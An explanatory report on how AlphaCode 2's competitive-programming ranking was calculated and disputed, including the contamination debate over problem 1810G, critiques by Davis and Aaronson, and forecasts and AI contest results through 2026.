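Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on twelve Codeforces contests, each with more than 8,000 participants. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the 77 problems, or about 33, and the original AlphaCode solved 25%, or about 19. Google DeepMind put AlphaCode 2 at the 85th percentile in the text of its report and at the 87th in a chart. To calculate the ranking, it assumed that AlphaCode 2 worked through the problems from easiest to hardest and finished the last one after two hours.

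Google DeepMind ranked AlphaCode 2 differently from AlphaCode. For AlphaCode, Li and colleagues found a rank in each contest and averaged the ranks. For AlphaCode 2, Google DeepMind divided each score by the best human score in that contest, averaged the results over all twelve contests, and looked up which percentile of people had that average score.

Averaging a system's scores and then ranking the average can give a higher ranking than averaging its ranks. Suppose a system gets 10% of the winner's score in one contest and 70% in another, and that these results beat 50% and 99% of contestants. Its average rank is about the 75th percentile, but its average score is 40% of the winner's, which might beat 93% of contestants because few score close to the winner. A few outstanding results can therefore raise the ranking a lot, and AlphaCode 2 beat more than 99.5% of contestants in its two best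 contests. Google DeepMind did not publish the results for each contest, so readers could not recalculate the ranking from the report.

AlphaCode 2 scored above the 90th percentile with human help. People specified extra properties that a correct program should have, and the system used them to filter its samples. The AlphaCode 2 Technical Report does not say who these people were or how much help they gave.

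### A reconstruction from public submissions

AlphaCode 2 submitted its programs through ordinary Codeforces accounts, which made an outside check possible. Horace He, who posts on the site as Chilli, found the accounts by their names, most of which were an adjective followed by an animal. Chilli picked one full run from October 2023 and recorded which problems AlphaCode 2 solved and how many wrong submissions it made before each solution. Chilli then looked for the rating of human contestants with similar scores.

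The average rating over eleven of the twelve contests (Chilli skipped one) was 1630, which the post's summary rounds up to about 1650. The solve rate was 43%, the same as Google DeepMind's. On Twitter, Horace He placed this rating between the 85th and 90th percentile of Codeforces users, which supports the official ranking. The rating fits less well with Google DeepMind's statement that AlphaCode 2 ranked between "Expert" and "Candidate Master", since Expert starts at 1600 and Candidate Master at 1900.

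The average covers very uneven results, including a rating of 1104 in one contest and 2196 in another. Speed explains much of the higher rating, since contestants rated as low as 1640 had solved the same problems in that round but more slowly. AlphaCode 2 solved one problem rated 3200, but the only others it solved above 1600 were rated 2200, 2100, 1800 and 1700. It failed a problem rated 1200 in every run, despite many attempts. Chilli suspected that the example tests were too weak to filter out wrong programs.

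Chilli also questioned the choice of contests. Eleven of the twelve were in division 2, where the strongest contestants do not compete for rating, so beating 85% of entrants is easier than it would be in division 1. The organisers of one contest declared it unrated halfway through, and many people probably stopped trying. The newest contest was from June, although the testing was in October and November, and Google DeepMind skipped at least one contest in between. Its report gives no reason for the selection, though none of this shows that it picked favourable contests. For AlphaCode, by contrast, Li and colleagues had used every large contest in a fixed period.

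### The dispute over problem 1810G

The problem rated 3200 was 1810G, "The Maximum Prefix", which Google DeepMind used to demonstrate AlphaCode 2. One Codeforces user counted only 21 people who solved it during the contest. Apart from 1810G, AlphaCode 2 solved only the three easiest problems in that contest. It needed seven attempts for the second of those but solved 1810G on its first submission.

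Codeforces users soon compared AlphaCode 2's programs with the editorial, the official solution, which had been online for about eight months. The loops had the same structure, and some variable names and formatting matched. Solutions people wrote during the contest looked quite different. Several users concluded that the training data must have included the editorial or a copy of it. Others replied that the solution is so short that correct programs are bound to look alike, and that the problem statement is unusually clear and mathematical, which would suit a language model.

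Rémi Leblond, who led the AlphaCode 2 project, answered on Twitter that the model had never seen the problem, its solutions or its editorial. He said the fine-tuning data ended well before the contest, a search of the pre-training data had found no copy, and the model had failed to recite the problem or the editorial in tests. According to him, the pre-trained model began to solve the problem only after considerable fine-tuning.

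Leblond also explained the two features that looked most suspicious. The public programs resembled one another because they all came from a single cluster. The "first try" was the first submission, made after the system had filtered and ranked a huge number of samples. The example test for this problem also happened to be very thorough. Before filtering, correct samples were several orders of magnitude rarer than on problems from the training set. The team added on Codeforces that AlphaCode 2 solved nearly 100% of the problems it had trained on.

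The low success rate is good evidence that 1810G was not among the fine-tuning problems, because each of those came with many solutions. It is weaker evidence that the pre-training data did not include the editorial, since a model might memorize a single copy only weakly. The search and the recitation tests address that possibility, but Leblond said he could reveal little about the data, and nobody outside the company could repeat the checks, so the public evidence does not settle whether there was a leak. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, call such contamination "notoriously challenging to measure and mitigate".

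Without 1810G, AlphaCode 2 would have solved about 32 problems instead of 33, lowering its solve rate from 43% to 42%. Its percentile could fall by more, since a hard problem is worth many points. 1810G is also the main evidence that AlphaCode 2 could solve problems far above its usual level.

Chilli and many other users asked for a live test. New problems have no editorial online for a model to learn from, and a live test would also have used real rather than simulated timing and avoided hand-picked contests. It could not have shown how AlphaCode 2 came to solve problem 1810G. It would have had to cover several contests, because AlphaCode's ranking had varied by more than 50 percentage points between contests.

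Later systems did face fresh problems. Willison (2025) reports that in September 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google both reached gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the main contest for university teams. OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems, eleven of them on the first submission, while the best human team solved eleven.

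## What commentators and forecasters concluded, and how their predictions fared

DeepMind claimed that AlphaCode performed at about the level of the median contestant on Codeforces. In February 2022 The Verge, a technology news site, called the system "as good as an average human programmer" in a headline. Ernest Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, pointed out that DeepMind had made no such claim. The Verge's article was more careful than its headline, and the excerpt on Slashdot includes a warning that AlphaCode's skills are not necessarily typical of an average coder's work.

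Others compared AlphaCode to a beginner. Paula Parisi (2022) reported in *Deepmind's AlphaCode AI Can Program Like Human Coders* that *Science*, which published the paper that December, put it on a par with a novice who has trained for a few months to a year. Codeforces founder Mike Mirzayanov told DeepMind that it had reached "the level of a promising new competitor". The result exceeded his expectations because even simple contest problems often require inventing an algorithm, which he considers the hardest part. Yujia Li of DeepMind told GeekWire that AlphaCode solved about 30% of problems with ten submissions each, while top programmers solve more than 90% with one.

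Some programmers doubted that contests measure the right thing. James Shore, in *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming*, argued that algorithms are a very small part of the job, which is mainly working out what people want and expressing it in code that is easy to change. Contest skill and more practical skill have since improved together, at least in OpenAI's models. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.6 points higher than its preview version, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. But the people who checked these issues removed the ones with unclear descriptions, so the test leaves out much of the work Shore described.

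J. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the commentary that accompanied the AlphaCode paper in *Science*. GeekWire quotes him as saying he was most surprised that AlphaCode has no built-in knowledge of how code is structured and learns it all from examples. He invited researchers who believed in combining learning with engineered knowledge to try to do better. In a passage quoted by SciTechDaily, he also thought that AlphaCode did remarkably well on new problems "regardless of the degree to which it 'truly' understands the task".

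Davis gave more weight to the engineering. Because people wrote the code that filters and selects the samples, he did not consider AlphaCode a case of machine learning succeeding unaided. The two views are compatible, since Kolter was writing about how the model learned to program and Davis about how the system chose its submissions. OpenAI's o3 later learned to do much of the checking itself, and it outscored another OpenAI system that used hand-built selection.

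### Would a longer program need 10^60 samples?

Davis compared AlphaCode to monkeys typing *Hamlet*. He wrote that DeepMind had trained the monkeys remarkably well but still needed a lot of them. His first argument was about how many it would need for longer programs.

1. AlphaCode needs a million samples to solve 34% of problems, with programs of about 20 lines.
2. The number of samples needed probably grows exponentially with the length of the program.
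3. A standard assignment in a second-year computer science class takes about 200 lines, ten times as many.
4. Such a program might therefore need (10^6)^10 = 10^60 samples.

Davis added that nobody could be sure of the second premise without an experiment. In the simplest version of the reasoning behind it, every line has the same independent chance q of being correct, so a program of n lines is entirely correct with chance q^n. If that chance is one in a million for 20 lines, q is about 50%, and 200 lines are all correct about once in 10^60 attempts.

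In *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, passed on a similar argument from a colleague. Aaronson compared AlphaCode to a quantum computer without error correction. Each operation on such a machine has a small chance of error, so the chance of an error-free run shrinks exponentially as the calculation gets longer. Researchers can repeat a short calculation until the right answer stands out, but a long one would take too many repetitions. Error correction removes this limit by repairing errors during the calculation.

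AlphaCode nevertheless astounded Aaronson. He listed the usual objections, including the million samples and the artificial setting of contests, and set them aside. Comparing AlphaCode with the AI of his student days, 20 to 25 years earlier, he felt as though a dog had started holding conversations in English and people were complaining about its grammar. One of the problems that impressed him hides a system of linear equations in a story about singers. The standard method for such systems takes time proportional to the cube of their size, but AlphaCode found a shortcut that takes time proportional to their size. In the comments, the computer scientist Boaz Barak changed the analogy to a dog that speaks eloquent paragraphs with few mistakes but reasons over longer stretches hardly better than other dogs.

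The weakest part of Davis's calculation is the starting figure. DeepMind chose to draw a million samples, but most of the problems AlphaCode solved needed far fewer, and it already solved 21% of problems with a thousand. Starting from a thousand gives 10^30, which is still hopelessly large, but the difference shows how much the result depends on the starting figure.

It depends just as much on the model. AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's result with a million, and more recent models often succeed with one. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these newer models on the problems from the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). A single sample from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, was correct 69.6% of the time. The table applies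 Davis's calculation to these figures, assuming every solution is 20 lines long.

| System | Samples needed for 20 lines | Implied chance that a line is right | Samples needed for 200 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | 1,000,000 | 50% | 10^60 |
| AlphaCode 2 | 100 | 79% | 10^20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4 | 98% | about 40 |

The required number still grows exponentially in every row, but it stops being a practical obstacle because a small improvement per line compounds over the whole program. The figures are only illustrative, since the three systems faced different problems and the 69.6% is an average over twelve problems, some much harder than others.

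The assumption that errors simply accumulate also fails for recent models. OpenAI's o1 can run its code, detect a failure and fix it within one sample. This is close to the error correction missing from Aaronson's comparison. If a programmer can test ten 20-line parts separately, even a model with AlphaCode's success rate would need ten million samples rather than 10^60. Each sample is much longer, however. Ficek and colleagues let their smaller model write up to 255,000 tokens per attempt during training, so some of the work that AlphaCode spread over many samples now happens inside one.

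Alexander Kruel, another commenter on Aaronson's post, had expected this in 2022. He noted that language models much larger than AlphaCode already existed and that larger models could need dramatically fewer samples. Within two years, AlphaCode 2 did need dramatically fewer samples, but Google never disclosed the size of its model, so size may not be the reason.

### Could it work without example tests?

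Davis also argued that AlphaCode depended completely on the example tests. It used them to throw out about 99% of its samples. Without them, it would have had to pick its ten submissions from about a hundred times as many programs, and Davis estimated that its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100. Human contestants find examples useful too, but he thought they could usually manage without them.

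The factor of 100 is about right for problems where correct samples are rare. On easy problems the loss would be smaller, because several of ten random samples might be correct anyway. Clustering might have recovered part of the loss, since it does not require known outputs.

Later models depend much less on examples. In OpenAI's tests, o1 solved 63.9% of the 65 programming projects in HackerRank Astra on the first attempt, without public tests. The company also used simulated Codeforces contests to measure how filtering affected o1-ioi, its system for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI).

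| Selection method for o1-ioi | Codeforces rating | Contestants beaten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1807 | 93% |
| Discard samples that fail the example tests | 2092 | 96% |
| Full selection method | 2214 | 98% |

Filtering raised the rating by 285 points, but the system was strong without it. In the first row, the model could still read the examples in the problem statement and run its own code on them, so this was not quite a test without examples. HackerRank Astra is better evidence against Davis's argument as a claim about language models in general, though the argument describes AlphaCode itself well.

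In March 2022 Davis also worried that AlphaCode might fail if the input format changed, because every contest problem he had looked at put the number of test cases on the first line. DeepMind had reworded problem statements but had not published a test with a different input format. OpenAI later trained o1-ioi specifically to write programs in the format that the IOI requires, which suggests that models can adapt to a new format with more training.

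### What AlphaCode implied about the pace of progress

People who follow AI risk discussed the AlphaCode paper online in February 2022, partly to decide whether to expect advanced AI sooner. They reported small changes to their forecasts. One participant guessed that AlphaCode had shortened their estimate of the time until advanced AI by a few months to a year, and thought it was not much more impressive than Codex. The same person doubted that doubling the model and its resources would improve the results by even 50%. AlphaCode 2 later solved about 70% more problems than AlphaCode with the same number of samples, but Google did not say how much computing this took, so the prediction remains untested.

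They also argued about which of two views of AI progress the paper supported. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects fast but continuous progress, with each system somewhat better than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a few insights could produce sudden jumps. One participant noted that AlphaCode's gains came from many small changes rather than a single decisive idea, which fits Christiano's view better. Another replied that if small changes can add up so quickly, progress may be faster overall, which sounds more like Yudkowsky's view. Someone else suggested describing the predictions directly instead of using the two names.

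OpenAI's later Codeforces ratings are a better test than AlphaCode's list of components, because they show what happened when developers found an important new method. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, was rated 808. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, produced o1-preview at 1258, o1 at 1673 and an early version of o3 at 2724. One main idea led to a very large rise in less than a year, but the rise came in several steps, each with more training, so it does not clearly support either picture.

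Participants also disagreed about the value of pre-training on text. DeepMind had found that a model pre-trained on GitHub code did slightly better than one pre-trained mostly on ordinary prose. Some took this as strong evidence that ordinary text would soon stop helping models to program. Others objected that DeepMind had not compared code alone with code and text together. They expected text to matter less for the final score as the amount of code grew, but thought starting from an existing language model would still save a lot of computation.

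AlphaCode 2 followed the second approach, starting from Gemini Pro, a general-purpose model, and did far better than AlphaCode. Gemini Pro differed from AlphaCode in many other ways, so it is unclear how much training on ordinary text contributed to the improvement. OpenAI also used general-purpose models for its entry at the 2025 ICPC finals.

### Forecasts made before the results

AlphaCode also prompted numerical forecasts. The Metaculus question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, about the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), opened on 13 September 2022 and drew 42 forecasters. Winning gold would require a much stronger performance than AlphaCode's, since each country sends its four best school students to the IOI and only about the top twelfth of them win gold.

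The rules required an AI to earn the equivalent of a gold medal on the most recent IOI, but it did not have to enter the contest officially. It had five hours for each set of three problems, up to 50 submissions per problem and no internet access. Its training data could not include the problems, and the rules set no limit on computing power.

Metaculus resolved the question to 3 February 2025. The date evidently refers to OpenAI's paper on reasoning models, which appeared that month. In that paper, o3 scored 396 on the 2024 problems, above the gold threshold of about 360. A commenter on a parallel market at Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money on future events, also cited this paper as the first gold. The final Metaculus median was 28 November 2025, almost ten months too late. Forecasters could keep updating their predictions, so the final median doesn't measure how well people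 predicted in 2022.

The Manifold market *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, with a deadline at the end of 2024, stood at about 40% at one point after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. One trader who bet on "no" argued that AI had become superhuman only in closed games, where it can generate endless training data by playing against itself, and that programming was different. Reinforcement learning on contest problems has since weakened this argument. A computer can run a program on the hidden tests and reward the model when it passes, which provides some of the automatic feedback available in a game.

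| Question | Forecast | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI gold before 2025 (Manifold) | 29% | September 2024 | No |
| IOI gold before 2025 (Manifold) | under 10% | November 2024 | No |
| IOI gold before 2026 (Manifold) | 84% | January 2025 | Yes |
| Win a Codeforces contest in 2024 (Metaculus) | about 1% | during 2024 | No |
| Beat the best human contestants by the end of 2024 (Manifold) | 7% | September 2024 | No |
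| Beat humans at the AtCoder finals in July 2025 (Manifold) | 25% | before the finals | No |

The first market came close to resolving the other way. It stood at 29% on Manifold in mid-September 2024, soon after OpenAI said that o1-ioi could reach a gold-medal score with 10,000 submissions per problem. Traders pointed out that the IOI allows only 50. One trader bought shares at under 10% that autumn, then sold them after OpenAI announced o3 in December, because nobody outside the company could test it in time. The Metaculus date fell 33 days after the deadline. Even if OpenAI had run the test earlier, it might still have missed the deadline, because it used a later version of o3 for the IOI problems than for Codeforces.

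Manifold traders' 84% estimate for gold before 2026 also predated the publication of OpenAI's result, so they had correctly concluded from o3's announcement that gold was near.

The Metaculus user RyanBeck (2024) asked *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?*, and 489 forecasters gave it a 1% chance. Their low estimate was well justified, since the best AI rating at the end of that year was 2727 and the highest human rating was 3985, according to Manifold. AI did not beat the best humans in 2024, but the gap closed within about a year and a half.

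### Contest results through 2026

In OpenAI's first attempt at the IOI, in 2024, o1-ioi placed at the 49th percentile. A year later, another OpenAI system beat all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). It earned this gold-medal result in a current contest rather than a later test on old problems, and met the "before 2026" deadline under either reading of the rules.

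OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the ICPC finals in September 2025. It needed nine submissions for the hardest one, according to a statement by OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad that Willison quotes. GPT-5 solved eleven, and an experimental model solved the twelfth and chose which programs to submit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, eight of them within 45 minutes. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, calculate that this would have placed it second among the 139 university teams. Its ten included a problem that no university team solved, about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts. The organisers confirmed that Gemini's solutions were correct but did not examine the system.

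In 2025, Zheng and colleagues found in *LiveCodeBench Pro* that the best model still solved none of their hard problems without external tools. They attributed the models' success mostly to precise coding and tool use rather than to better reasoning.

The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo in July 2026 tested that judgement directly. AtCoder is a Japanese contest site, and its finals have one division for open-ended optimisation and another for algorithms. In 2025 an OpenAI model came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak in the optimisation division and did not compete in the algorithm division. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won both divisions in 2026. Dębiak describes AtCoder's algorithm problems as very hard to think through but fairly easy to code, so precise coding alone could not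 have won that division. OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved, and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. It had no internet access and needed about three hours for one problem, which it failed repeatedly before solving.

The following month, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a system on the 2026 IOI problems before the organisers released them. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The top human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, as People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms. The IOI did not supervise the unofficial run, but the team kept to the contest's limits on time, submissions and internet access.

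NVIDIA's method still resembles AlphaCode's. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the system groups similar ones and submits ten. Unlike AlphaCode, the model then receives the scores of those ten and uses them to write the next batch, for up to five rounds. On the 2025 IOI problems, this feedback raised the larger model's average score from 344 after the first round to 502 after the fifth.
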